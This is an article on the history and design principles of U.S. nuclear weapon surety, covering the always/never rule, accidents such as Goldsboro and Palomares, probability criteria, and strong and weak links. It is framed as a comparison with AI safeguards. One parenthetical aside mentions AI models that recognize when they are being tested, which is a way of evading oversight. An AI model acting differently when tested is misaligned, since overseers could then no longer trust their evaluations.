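# Nuclear weapon surety: fail-safe and tamper-resistant design, and its limits as a model for AI safeguards

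## What nuclear weapon surety has to achieve

Nuclear weapon surety is the engineering and administration that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating by accident or without authorization, while leaving it able to detonate when ordered. In the United States, the Department of Defense, which holds the weapons for most of their lives, shares this work with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design them. One of those laboratories, Sandia in New Mexico, is responsible for the safety of the weapon as a whole. Much of the published literature is by Sandia engineers describing their own work.

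Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the Department of Energy did not adopt the term "surety" until 1984, when it retitled its annual safety report to the President. At Sandia the term came to cover safety, security, use control and reliability. Reliability is included because a weapon that could never detonate would be safe but useless. Anyone who wants to apply this engineering to AI agents has to start with what it was built to do and what it was built to guard against.

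### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorized it, and must never detonate otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters.

The two requirements conflict in the hardware. As Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, every part that blocks an unwanted detonation may also fail to unblock when the weapon is meant to fire. If a safety switch in the only path to the detonators sticks open once in a thousand commands, it lowers the weapon's reliability by a tenth of a percent, however much it improves safety. A second such switch in series lowers it by about as much again. The armed services resisted some safety devices for this reason.

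In practice, "always" has been the more flexible requirement, because planners can make up for a dud by sending a second weapon but cannot undo an accidental nuclear explosion. Stevens reports that the first designers aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000 uses, because the country had nuclear material for only a few weapons and could not spare one. By the early 1950s material was more plentiful, and a joint committee relaxed the goal to one dud in a hundred. The government later set limits of one in a million and one in a billion on the probability of accidental detonation.

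"Never" covers two kinds of danger. *Safety*, in the narrow sense, guards against accidents such as fire, a crash, lightning or a technician's mistake. *Use control* guards against people who would set the weapon off without authority, while still letting authorized people use it. Physical security, meaning fences and guards, is separate; use control is for cases where those have failed. Stevens defines accident safety as a probability. He thinks no meaningful probability exists for use control, because the risk depends on who is trying and what they know, so analysts work through threat scenarios instead.

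The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), which governs the military side, has a separate standard for each of four dangers: accidents, deliberate arming or launch without orders, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorized access, which now includes digital access. According to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

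Engineers defended the separation too. In 1967 Jack Howard of Sandia, who had recently chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the civilian weapons agency, wrote to the physicist Edward Teller urging careful thought before anyone mixed safety requirements with use-control requirements. One reason for caution is that a coded lock protects a weapon only until somebody enters the code, and the bomber carrying it can still crash after that.

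### From removable capsules to sealed pits

For safety purposes, a nuclear weapon has three parts: an electrical system that arms and fires it, chemical explosive, and nuclear material. A nuclear explosion requires all three to work together as designed.

Early American weapons exploited this by keeping the nuclear material apart from the rest, in a removable capsule. Crews put the capsule in only when a strike was under way, often in the bomb bay of an aircraft already flying. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, since the weapon did not physically exist until somebody assembled it. When a bomber carrying such a bomb crashed and burned near Albuquerque in 1950, no sequence of electrical faults could have produced a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear material was not in the bomb. Stevens describes the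 protection as absolute rather than probabilistic, with deliberate human action as the one exception. The arrangement also served use control, because even a disloyal crew would have needed to get the capsule from a custodian of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then owned the nuclear material.

Keeping the nuclear capsule outside the weapon ruled out a nuclear explosion, but the chemical explosive could still detonate. Stevens, an Army officer in 1952 and 1953, watched a crew run a final test on a training model fitted with inert parts. A technician saw a reading that meant electrical power had arrived too early. He took the step that was supposed to make the weapon safe, but the firing circuit went off. In a real weapon, hundreds of pounds of explosive would have detonated and killed everyone in the building. The protection against a nuclear explosion also weakened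 somewhat when later designs carried the capsule inside the weapon, with a mechanism to insert it in flight.

The demand for readiness ended the arrangement. Preparing an early weapon took time, and its batteries lasted less than a month once charged. The services accepted this while they expected ample warning of a war, but they stopped expecting it as fear of a surprise attack grew. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes other drawbacks of capsules: somebody had to keep track of them, handling them exposed workers to radiation, and inserting one in mid-flight was delicate and could go wrong. Nobody could insert one into a missile warhead on its way to the target. Designers also wanted to get more out of scarce nuclear material, and Stevens considers this the main attraction of the alternative, the sealed-pit weapon, whose nuclear material is built in permanently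 at the factory. The first sealed-pit weapon entered the stockpile in late 1956.

Sealed-pit weapons left the plant complete, so every stored weapon now had two routes to an accidental nuclear explosion. The electrical system might fire the explosive as designed but at the wrong time, or a crash or fire might set off the explosive directly. Designers could make either route very improbable but could no longer eliminate it, so the argument became one about probabilities. A chemical explosion alone also became more serious, because it would scatter plutonium as fine particles that people could inhale. Whoever held the weapon now had all of it, because no civilian custodian kept back the essential part.

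### The accident record

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describe 32 accidents, none of which produced "even a partial inadvertent U.S. nuclear detonation". The term "accident" here includes the loss of a weapon, a fire, a chemical explosion, contamination, or any actual or implied hazard to the public.

The official count of U.S. nuclear weapons accidents is less reliable than it looks. In *How Many Broken Arrows?* (2014), Maggelet and Oskins, who specialize in these accidents, report that the official list grew from 17 entries in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. It still omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, they note, although the Pentagon told the press about at least two of them at the time. *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980*, a reprint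 with critical commentary, describes the official accounts as "incomplete, uneven, and vague". None of these criticisms challenges the central claim that no accident produced a nuclear yield, which would be hard to hide.

Two of the 32 accidents spread radioactive material widely. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain, and seven of the eleven airmen died. Searchers found one weapon on land and, in April, another in the sea. The chemical explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the countryside. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near the air base at Thule in Greenland. All four of its weapons burned and their explosive detonated. The clean-up took four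 months and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The Air Force had been keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, but stopped the day after the Thule crash.

Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear yield are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of a yield of up to about 9 percent per accident. The record therefore does not prove that the weapons were safe, although officials in the 1960s read it that way. The upper limit is higher still for weapons capable of a nuclear yield, because the early accidents involved weapons with removable capsules, which could not have given one. A Sandia engineer later judged that a single switch was all that prevented a detonation at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. Weaver argues that accidents were too few, and too different from one another, to show how a weapon would fare in the next one.

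### The limits of 1968

The odds of an accidental nuclear explosion could not be zero, so someone had to decide what odds were acceptable. One early Pentagon study, from the 1950s, assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as great natural disasters, as Weaver retells it. It recommended a ceiling of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs.

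By the mid-1960s the usual figure was one in a million, but nobody could be sure what it counted. A typical requirement gave the number for storage, transport and handling and left it there, without adding "per weapon", "per year" or "per accident". Carl Walske, then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw where this could lead. If one in a million applied to each weapon, and the country had 10,000 weapons, a critic could multiply the two:

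10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻²

This is a one in a hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere in the stockpile, which no politician could defend. Sandia's designers had meant a one in a million chance for a weapon that was already in an accident, but other agencies included the chance of an accident in the figure. By their calculation, a weapon that detonated in one crash out of a thousand could still pass as "one in a million" if its designers put the chance of a crash at one in a thousand.

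Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 settled the units. It distinguishes normal environments, the conditions of storage, handling and operation in which a weapon must stay fully reliable, from abnormal ones, in which it need not. The handbook's examples of the first include a launch at ten times the force of gravity and a two-inch drop in a container. Its examples of the second include an aircraft accident, a lightning strike, a fire aboard ship and a bullet. A companion rule on the explosive followed on 3 April. Together they read:

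| Situation | Event to prevent | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments, before launch or the pre-arm signal | Premature nuclear detonation from component malfunction | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before launch or the pre-arm signal | Premature nuclear detonation from component malfunction | 1 in 1,000,000 per exposure or accident |
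| Detonation of the explosive starting at any one point | Nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT | 1 in 1,000,000 per such detonation |

(The pre-arm signal is an input that a bomb must receive before the later steps of arming can happen. For a warhead on a missile the corresponding moment is the launch.)

The first two rows are the Walske criteria. Walske multiplied the first row's limit of 10⁻⁹ per weapon by a stockpile of 10⁴ weapons to get a risk of one in 100,000 over the stockpile's life, which he thought the public would probably accept. The second row assumes that an accident has already happened. Designers get no credit for things that prevent accidents, such as careful pilots or good brakes, and have to show what the weapon does once the aircraft is on fire. Although accidents are the more dangerous condition, the second limit is a thousand times looser because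 every weapon spends its life in normal environments and few ever meet an abnormal one. If one weapon in a thousand has an accident during its life, the two rows contribute the same amount of risk.

One-point safety, the third row, covers the second route, in which a crash or fire sets off the explosive directly. A blow or flame will almost certainly start the detonation in one place, and the rule requires that such a detonation produce practically no nuclear yield. The words "any one point" closed a loophole similar to the one Walske had closed. Stevens recalls a case in which a detonation starting at one particular point had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Defenders of the design argued that the chance of a detonation starting there was perhaps another one in 1,000, which made the combined chance one in a million. Stevens regards this habit of multiplying guesses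 as a basic weakness of probabilistic risk assessment. After April 1968, the weapon had to meet the limit even if the detonation started at the worst possible point.

The two Walske criteria cover only detonation "due to component malfunctions", in the absence of any input except specified signals such as those for monitoring. They do not cover detonation by someone who obtains and sends the proper signals, so the one-in-a-billion figure does not measure protection against theft, mutiny or sabotage.

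### What "fail safe" means for a weapon

In an abnormal environment, such as an accident, a weapon must by definition stay safe but no longer has to work. Only the "never" requirement still applies, not the "always", and this makes the problem tractable. Designers can let the accident ruin the weapon, provided they make its parts fail in the right order. "Fail safe" here means that a damaged weapon becomes permanently unable to produce a nuclear detonation. Plummer and Greenwood stress that the failure should be predictable and irreversible, which is also a principle of Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, the design approach that Sandia developed after 1968. The Department of Defense adds that the protection must hold with or without human intervention, so designers rely mostly on passive features.

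Few machines have a safe state as easy to define as a nuclear weapon's, which is to be permanently inoperable. An airliner at cruising height has no safe state, since shutting everything down would kill the passengers. Nobody needs a weapon in a burning aircraft to work, so if it fails permanently, the only loss is the weapon. Staying inoperable also takes no power or judgement, and no part of the weapon counteracts it. This definition of safety is narrow, though, because it covers only nuclear yield. The two weapons that exploded at Palomares produced none, so they had failed safe in this sense, but they still spread plutonium across the Spanish countryside.

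## Early safety switches and environmental sensing devices

Once designers had sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, they had to keep electrical power away from its detonators, and in the 1950s they did this mostly with switches. Makers of ordinary bombs leave a physical gap between the part that starts the explosion and the main explosive, which Stevens compares to two lengths of water pipe that stay unconnected until water is needed. Sandia instead interrupted the electrical supply, like a shut valve in a connected pipe. This suited a weapon with electrical detonators, but someone could switch on the power by mistake, just as someone could open a valve.

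### The ready/safe switch

The ready/safe switch, also called the arm/safe switch, controlled whether the weapon's own batteries could power the parts that arm and fire it. A small electric motor, running on 28 volts of direct current from the aircraft, moved a set of contacts between an open position, "safe", and a closed one. When a crew member set the control to arm the bomb, the motor closed the contacts. The bomb still had to leave the aircraft and go through further steps before it could detonate. The switch was meant to prevent a detonation if the bomb fell or its batteries activated when nobody had decided to use it.

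The switch mattered more after 1954, when Sandia began to use thermal batteries, because a stored bomb then held its own source of power. These batteries are inert until an electrical pulse heats them, and they keep indefinitely, so they could stay inside the weapon permanently. Engineers called the result a "wooden bomb" because in principle it needed no more care than a piece of wood.

Stevens calls these switches Sandia's first nuclear safety components, but says its managers did not always treat them that way. Del Olson, an engineer on the project that produced the Mark 39 hydrogen bomb, ran into a technical problem with one of the switches that threatened the delivery date. The vice president in charge told him a delay was unacceptable, which Stevens takes to mean some loss of safety would have been acceptable. Olson and his colleagues fixed the fault in time.

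In 1955 two of Sandia's project leaders disagreed about how many switches a bomb needed. Don Cotter, responsible for the Mark 28, wanted two arm/safe switches at different points in the electrical system, and a third switch that would close only when the bomb was on its way to a target. Lee Hollingsworth, responsible for the Mark 39, wanted only the low-voltage ready/safe switch. Neither had authority over the other, and nobody independent of the projects was there to decide, so both designs went into the stockpile.

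The ready/safe switch was vulnerable because it responded to an ordinary voltage. Weaver points out that the 28 volts meant to reach the motor only on the crew's order could also come from a loose wire or a short circuit in a damaged aircraft. A crew member could also bump the control or play with it out of boredom. The T-249, the control box then used on almost all nuclear bombers, made such mistakes easier because arming a bomb took only two simple switching operations. Sandia redesigned the box and proposed a second switch, the war-peace switch, elsewhere in the cockpit so that a second person would have to agree. Both changes reduced the risk from a careless crew, but neither protected against a short circuit further along the wiring.

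### The environmental sensing device

An environmental sensing device (ESD), usually an accelerometer or barometer, keeps an arming circuit open until it senses the acceleration or air pressure expected during delivery. Because it responds to the weapon's physical surroundings, no switch in the cockpit can operate it.

Sandia first put ESDs into missile warheads because of an argument about sabotage. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed the W49, a warhead for the first American long-range missiles. Stevens argued for Sandia that the warhead was inert until it received two separate signals, which the missile would send only after launch. The group was not satisfied, and added a standard paragraph to its report saying that anyone who knew the circuits and had some equipment, a little time and the intent could detonate this warhead or any other it had investigated. Guards and fences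 were therefore the main protection.

Stevens's supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, did not want to leave it to the guards. He had Stevens fit the warhead with a pair of prototype switches that Sandia was developing for the Mark 28 bomb. After the Army objected to a switch that would close during re-entry, Sandia turned the devices round so that they responded to the launch instead.

The version Sandia then developed for most of the stockpile responded to changes in velocity, which clearly distinguish a launch from rough handling. A warhead that falls two inches onto a floor lands at about one metre per second, while a missile accelerating at ten times the acceleration of gravity gains nearly a hundred metres per second every second. Until the ESD has sensed a velocity change on the scale of a launch, a signal at the warhead's connector cannot complete the arming circuit.

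An environmental sensing device (ESD) protects against a technician's error. John Foster, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, once saw a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently without permission. The device also makes the warhead much less useful to a thief, who might be able to supply a voltage but would need the missile to produce the launch conditions that the device senses. However, this protection requires a weapon that travels to its target in a distinctive way. Soldiers put demolition charges in place by hand, so an ESD has nothing to sense, and Sandia's search for a substitute led to the coded switches that became permissive action links.

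Between 1959 and 1961 Sandia ran a multimillion-dollar programme to fit ESDs and similar devices to all the warheads going to Europe. The engineers called them "goofproofers", and an Air Force representative is said to have replied that his service had no goof-offs. The universal ESD needed parts made to within 20 millionths of an inch, and Stevens credits this effort with prompting Willis Whitfield of Sandia to invent the clean room. But the weapons had no common safety design. When Stevens diagrammed where each project had put its ESDs, he found that philosophies differed between project groups and sometimes within a single group.

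An ESD works much less well in a bomb than in a missile warhead. A missile warhead in storage will never experience a launch by accident, but delivering a bomb consists largely of dropping it, and a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft drops in the same way. A barometer or accelerometer can confirm that the bomb is falling, but it cannot measure whether anyone meant to drop it. Plummer and Greenwood count this among the main lessons of the period: accidents often mimic delivery. (AI models that recognize tests raise a related problem, in which the guarded system itself does the sensing.)

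In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the safety controls on sealed-pit weapons, including "four separate control mechanisms" that all had to operate before a detonation, made the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, includes both statements. It also includes a much more cautious 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson. The study estimated the chance of a spontaneous nuclear detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million, but it described safety as a matter of relying on favorable odds and devoted many of its pages to what people might do.

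### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The bomber broke up, three of its eight crew died, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out at between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. Either could have exploded with about 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

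The crew had left both bombs set to "safe". Each bomb also had safing pins, which somebody had to pull out before it could begin to arm, and the crew could do this from a distance with lanyards. When the aircraft came apart, it pulled the lanyards just as a crew member would have done. Both bombs then began the sequence that normally follows a deliberate release. From there their histories differ, as Sandia's investigators found in an analysis the following month, which the National Security Archive summarizes:

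| | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting when it left the aircraft | Safe | Safe |
| Safing pins | Lanyards pulled them out | Lanyards pulled them out |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Arming steps that depend on the parachute | Ran | Did not run |
| Arm/safe switch after landing | Still at "safe" | Indicator at "armed", contacts damaged |
| Condition on the ground | Largely intact | Broken apart |

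Weapon 1 had therefore gone through most of what a bomb goes through in an attack. It did not detonate because its arm/safe switch was still open, so the firing signal could not reach the explosive. In Weapon 2, impact with the ground turned the same kind of switch to "armed", but the parachute had not opened, so a timer that depended on it never started the high-voltage battery.

Each bomb was stopped by a safeguard that did not protect the other. The accident reproduced the falling sequence in Weapon 1, but the switch stopped that bomb. Weapon 2's switch moved, but its falling sequence was not completed.

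According to the official accident summary, no conventional explosive went off at Goldsboro, though some later retellings say it did. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, reprints the summary word for word, including its last sentence, "No explosion occurred." Wolfgang states separately that the explosive did not detonate in either bomb. An explosion would also have scattered radioactive material, and Stevens reports no detectable radiation at the site. He also notes that one part containing uranium was still missing after searchers dug to 50 feet, and that the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

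It is harder to determine how close the bombs came to a nuclear explosion. When the National Security Archive released Sandia's analysis on 9 June 2014, its announcement implied that Weapon 2 was the more dangerous. Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014) preserves the original wording, which said the weapon "could have detonated" if the crash had not also damaged the switch contacts. Two days later the Archive revised its page, which now says that Weapon 2 was not close to detonation and that Weapon 1 came closest. The revision fits the evidence better, since intact contacts would have been useless without battery power.

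The dispute over Weapon 1 is about how much credit the switch deserves. According to the Archive's account, the switch worked exactly as it was supposed to but was also highly vulnerable. Robert McNamara, who had become Secretary of Defense three days before the accident, later said that an explosion was prevented by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". This is a loose description of the hardware, because the part that held was a switch. It makes more sense as a description of what could have closed the switch.

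Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, made that argument in a memo of 22 October 1969. The memo, *Goldsboro Revisited*, remained classified until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a copy, which *The Guardian* published in 2013. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb and found that the accident had damaged or activated three of them. The only one left was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", as Weaver quotes him. A short circuit in the bomber as it broke up could have supplied the voltage to close the switch, and Jones concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to Lincoln Daily News (2013).

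Jones's case is strong because, as Weaver reports, he had found several instances of weapons flown with the switch already enabled, through shorted wires or human error. Stevens describes a similar discovery in 1962, when crews unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found that their high-voltage switches, the additional switches Cotter had argued for, were in the armed position. The Pentagon did not count this as an accident. An engineer named Paul Souder took seven months to find the cause, which was a loose nut in a junction box. It had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the crew's control box.

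None of this gives a probability that Weapon 1 would have detonated, because nobody knows how often a disintegrating B-52 would put 28 volts on that particular line. But Jones's count shows why "four separate control mechanisms" had sounded safer than it was. The mechanisms were separate pieces of hardware, and the aircraft's breakup alone defeated three of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

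Sandia had already designed a partial remedy, a modification called Alt 197 that removed the lanyards, among other changes. Kits were on their way to the Air Force when the bomber crashed. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, had wanted the lanyards removed since 1959, though for operational reasons. After the accident the Air Force took every bomb of this type off alert until crews had made the change. According to Stevens, nobody in the weapon safety community was responsible for checking whether such modifications reached the weapons on time.

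### Bunker Hill and the combinations nobody listed

The Goldsboro accident had resembled normal use. An accident at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana on 8 December 1964 exposed a different gap. A B-58 bomber was taxiing in an exercise when the aircraft ahead increased its engine power. The jet blast and ice on the ground sent the B-58 off the taxiway. Its landing gear hit a concrete manhole box, and the aircraft caught fire. Parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned. According to the official summary, contamination stayed in the immediate area and crews removed it.

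Wolfgang singles out this accident because the weapons went through extreme cold and then the intense heat of the fire, a combination their designers had not anticipated. A designer may know how a part behaves in the cold, and how it behaves in a fire that starts at room temperature, but not how it behaves if it is already very cold when the fire reaches it.

Stevens, who was working in a related job at Sandia at the time, recalls "no particular concern" among its weapon developers about how their hardware behaved in accidents. The lesson that Wolfgang and Donnell draw from Bunker Hill is therefore partly hindsight, though the problem it illustrates is real. Donnell lists fire, crushing, shock and stray electrical energy as hazards that may all occur in one accident, and says that designers should assume they come together or in the worst possible order. These hazards can occur in 64 different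 sequences, counting sequences of one, two, three or four. Fires also vary in how hot they are and which side of the weapon they reach first, so no laboratory could test a weapon against every possibility.

### Fault trees and burned boards

Engineers had tried to deal with this variety by calculating probabilities with fault trees. A fault tree starts from the event the analyst wants to prevent and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two independent failures if both must occur, and adds them as an approximation if either would be enough. Repeating this for every component gives a probability of the event for the whole weapon.

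The figure depends on what the analyst assumes about each component. Plummer and Greenwood explain that Sandia's analysts went wrong by assuming that solder would melt in a fire and leave the circuit open, and that a fault to ground (an accidental connection between a live wire and the weapon's metal body) would disable it. Both assumptions relied on damage from the accident to keep the weapon safe, and neither had a technical basis.

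Suppose, for illustration, that a fire has a one in 100 chance of sending stray power towards the detonators, and that an analyst estimates a one in 10,000 chance that the wiring still conducts, because the solder should have melted. The combined probability is one in a million, which meets the limit that Walske set in 1968. If burned wiring actually conducts one time in ten, the true probability is one in a thousand. The analyst multiplied correctly, but the wrong estimate for the wiring made the risk look a thousand times smaller than it is.

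Better computing would not have helped. In the mid-1960s Sandia tried to write a program to produce such equations automatically, mainly for reliability work, and tested it on an imaginary electric kitchen stove. Stevens recalls that the stove was too complicated for the program. A faster computer would have handled the stove, but the equations would still have depended on the same assumptions about solder.

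The safety department that Sandia set up in 1968 took the simpler approach of exposing components to those conditions and observing what happened. According to Weaver, the results shocked even the people doing the work. Circuit boards melted and formed unintended connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. A mechanical blow or a stray electrical signal could force a switch closed. The department collected the damaged hardware in what it called the "burned board room" and showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting Pentagon officials.

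The existing safety case rested on the claim that fire disconnects circuits. A few boards in the display, on which fire had made new connections, were enough to refute that claim, even though they did not show how often a burning weapon would short in a dangerous way. The boards also undermined confidence in the ready/safe switch. Plummer and Greenwood say that once insulation and boards have begun to burn, 28 volts can relatively easily appear across the terminals of a safety device.

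Sandia did not get a better number from the burned boards. In the mid-1970s, a formal review of the stockpile concluded that, for certain accident conditions, nobody could predict the point at which a weapon would detonate. Analysis could not even show "how 'unsafe' a weapon was", according to an internal Sandia history that the National Security Archive published.

### From listing accidents to engineering the response

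Sandia's safety engineers stopped trying to base the case for safety on a list of possible accidents or on predictions of how a thousand ordinary parts would behave in one, because nobody could produce either. Donnell gives the resulting requirement that the design must be safe in any accident, including one nobody anticipated. He adds that hardware can count as protection in an accident only if somebody designed it specifically for that purpose. Solder that happens to melt does not count, but a part chosen because its material fails at a known temperature can, since a material's melting point does not depend on how the fire started.

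Engineers enclose the parts essential to detonation in a small region of the weapon and rely on a few components to control what happens there, so they don't have to predict how every wire will behave in every fire. The rest of the weapon may burn, short or send false signals in ways that nobody can foresee. Designers still included a device to sense the bomb's flight, a much sturdier one called the trajectory strong link, but they no longer relied on it to show that somebody meant to use the weapon. For that they added a separate signal that an accident would be extremely unlikely to produce.

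Testing remained necessary, but its purpose changed. Donnell explains that full tests under accident conditions are prohibitively expensive and usually destroy the hardware, and that no number of them could cover every possible accident. Engineers therefore identify the few features that safety depends on, control how the factory makes them, and sample the stockpile over the years to check that those features still behave as intended.

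## Exclusion regions, strong links and weak links

Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) is Sandia's name for the approach that replaced lists of accidents. Stevens, who managed the safety department, dates its central idea to mid-1969 and the first internal paper on it to spring 1970. He recalls that his staff stopped asking how a weapon would behave in a fire and began asking whether it would behave as they had predicted.

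Sandia's engineers usually present ENDS as three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. A weapon sealed inside a perfect barrier would be safe but unusable, so the barrier needs an opening, called the strong link, that only a deliberate act can unlock. No barrier or strong link survives every fire, so a part that the weapon cannot work without, called the weak link, has to fail before they do.

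Wolfgang calls isolation the first among equals because the other two principles exist to support it. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, describes the reasoning in four steps. Designers first make the weapon unresponsive to as many kinds of energy as they can. They then isolate whatever still responds. Where the isolation would also block the energy needed for authorized use, they add an opening that can be locked and unlocked. Finally, for any of these protections that might fail, they add a part that fails first and irreversibly.

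### The barrier

The exclusion region is the enclosed volume that holds the parts essential to detonation. Weaver describes its barriers as complete Faraday cages, closed conducting shells that keep out external electrical energy. Electricity is the main concern, but heat and mechanical blows also matter if they could start the detonation sequence. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the barrier must block every form of energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

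Donnell says that some energy gets through any barrier, so designers also have to choose what the parts inside will respond to. This choice determines how much leakage they can tolerate. Wolfgang's example of a bad choice is a weapon that responds to 440-volt, three-phase electricity, a common commercial supply that the weapon could easily come into contact with in an accident.

The barrier lets engineers stop worrying about most of the weapon's wiring. Before such barriers, a damaged circuit board could put the safety of a whole weapon in doubt. Stevens recalls a test in which Sandia passed a very large current through a board from the W72, a warhead that had just entered production. Charring and spattered metal connected circuits that should have been separate. Sandia urged the government to halt production and recall the few finished units, and then added fuses to the design. In a weapon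 built on ENDS, a board outside the exclusion region can char in the same way without undermining the case for safety.

Strong links do not protect against every route to an explosion. Brewer sorts the routes by how energy reaches the explosive. In a "front door" scenario, the weapon's own stored energy operates the detonators, as in an attack. In a "side door" scenario, another energy source does. In a "back door" scenario, something sets off the explosive directly, and the detonators matter little or not at all. A strong link controls the front door, and the barrier around it has to cover the side door. If a bomb hits the ground hard enough to set off its explosive, as two did at Palomares, the strong link makes no difference. The one-point safety rule limits the nuclear yield of such an explosion.

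### Inside a strong link

Marcus Craig, a Sandia manager quoted in Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, compares the firing system to a vault and the strong links to its doors. The vocabulary can be confusing, because an electrical switch is "open" when no current can pass. An open switch therefore corresponds to a shut vault door, and both are in the safe state.

In the older ready/safe switch, the motor moved the contacts directly. Donnell counts 25 of these switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error. A strong link also contains motors or similar devices, but it has a mechanism between them and the contacts.

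Plummer and Greenwood divide a strong link into four elements. The *driver*, a motor or solenoid (a coil that moves a metal rod when current flows), turns electrical pulses into motion. Simple direct or alternating current can operate it, so a driver alone would be no safer than the old switch.

The *pattern discriminator* prevents this. Two independent drivers must move it through a fixed sequence of steps, often 24, and in most strong links a wrong step locks it permanently. The same lock-up would make the weapon a dud if a fault garbled the signal during an authorized attack. Designers must choose a sequence that an accident is very unlikely to reproduce.

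The *energy control element* moves to let energy into the exclusion region once the discriminator has completed its sequence. Designers have used electrical contacts, magnetic parts, explosive pellets, and optical fibres or prisms for it.

The *status monitor* indicates whether the strong link is safe or enabled. Crews and maintenance workers need to know this.

Strong links have always been mechanical because engineers can predict how mechanical parts will behave in an accident. A metal part that blocks a shutter keeps blocking it until the metal bends, breaks or melts, and engineers can measure how much force or heat that takes. Weaver adds that a strong link should stay in its safe state even when an accident damages it beyond use. Brewer describes one way to achieve this, which is to design the link so that faults that stop it from operating do not also release its shutter. A broken part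 then makes the weapon less reliable without making it less safe.

The electrical strong link for the W76-1, a refurbished submarine warhead, has 250 pieces of 180 kinds. Sandia Lab News describes engineers assembling tiny weapon parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

### Why there are two

Designers generally put two strong links in series, so that energy has to pass through both. Two identical links would share any design flaw, and whatever forced one would probably force the other. Plummer and Greenwood therefore recommend using two different types of mechanism. Ideally, each would also pass a different form of energy and have its own weak link, but they admit that weapons often don't meet this ideal because space is limited and some kinds of weak link are unacceptable.

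In the classic arrangement, the two strong links also need different signals. The *intent* strong link needs one that starts with a person's deliberate decision to use the weapon, and the *trajectory* strong link needs one that depends on the weapon's flight towards its target.

The intent and trajectory strong links each cover a case that the other would miss. The parachute fall of the first Goldsboro bomb might have unlocked a trajectory strong link, but an intent strong link would have stayed locked because nobody had sent the intent signal. If someone sent that signal by mistake to a bomb on a parked aircraft, the trajectory strong link would stay locked because the bomb had not moved.

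The pair is weakest after a crew has sent the intent signal on the way to a target. If the aircraft then breaks up, the fall may meet the remaining conditions for arming. The one-in-a-million limit of 1968 applies only before the pre-arm signal. From then until the firing set arms near the target, Brewer lists much looser limits of one in a thousand for a bomb and one in ten thousand for a warhead.

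The W76-1 divides these safety functions somewhat differently. According to Sandia Lab News, an accelerometer closes its circuits only after sensing the missile's boost. Two strong links, one with an electrical shutter and one with a magnetic shutter, then each need a separate signal. They guard against an accident that bypasses the accelerometer and supplies unintended power.

### The weak link

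Fires from jet fuel or rocket propellant are among the most common accidents, and Weaver notes that even the most exotic alloys may weaken or melt in them. A stronger barrier would only delay the failure, so Sandia's designers relied on the fact that a weapon in an accident no longer has to work.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early and permanently in a particular kind of accident. The usual published example is the capacitor that stores the electrical energy for the detonators. Its designers include a material that melts at a relatively low temperature, so a jet fuel fire permanently disables the capacitor. If the capacitor worked again after cooling, the weapon could become dangerous again once the fire went out, because the strong links might be ruined by then.

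Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube, often red, in a commercial fire sprinkler. The tube melts early in a fire and lets the water flow, long before the steel head is hot enough to malfunction. The sprinkler still has to deliver water after that, whereas a weapon with a melted capacitor has nothing left to do. (AI researchers have tried to train models that lose dangerous abilities when someone tampers with them, which is a similar idea.)

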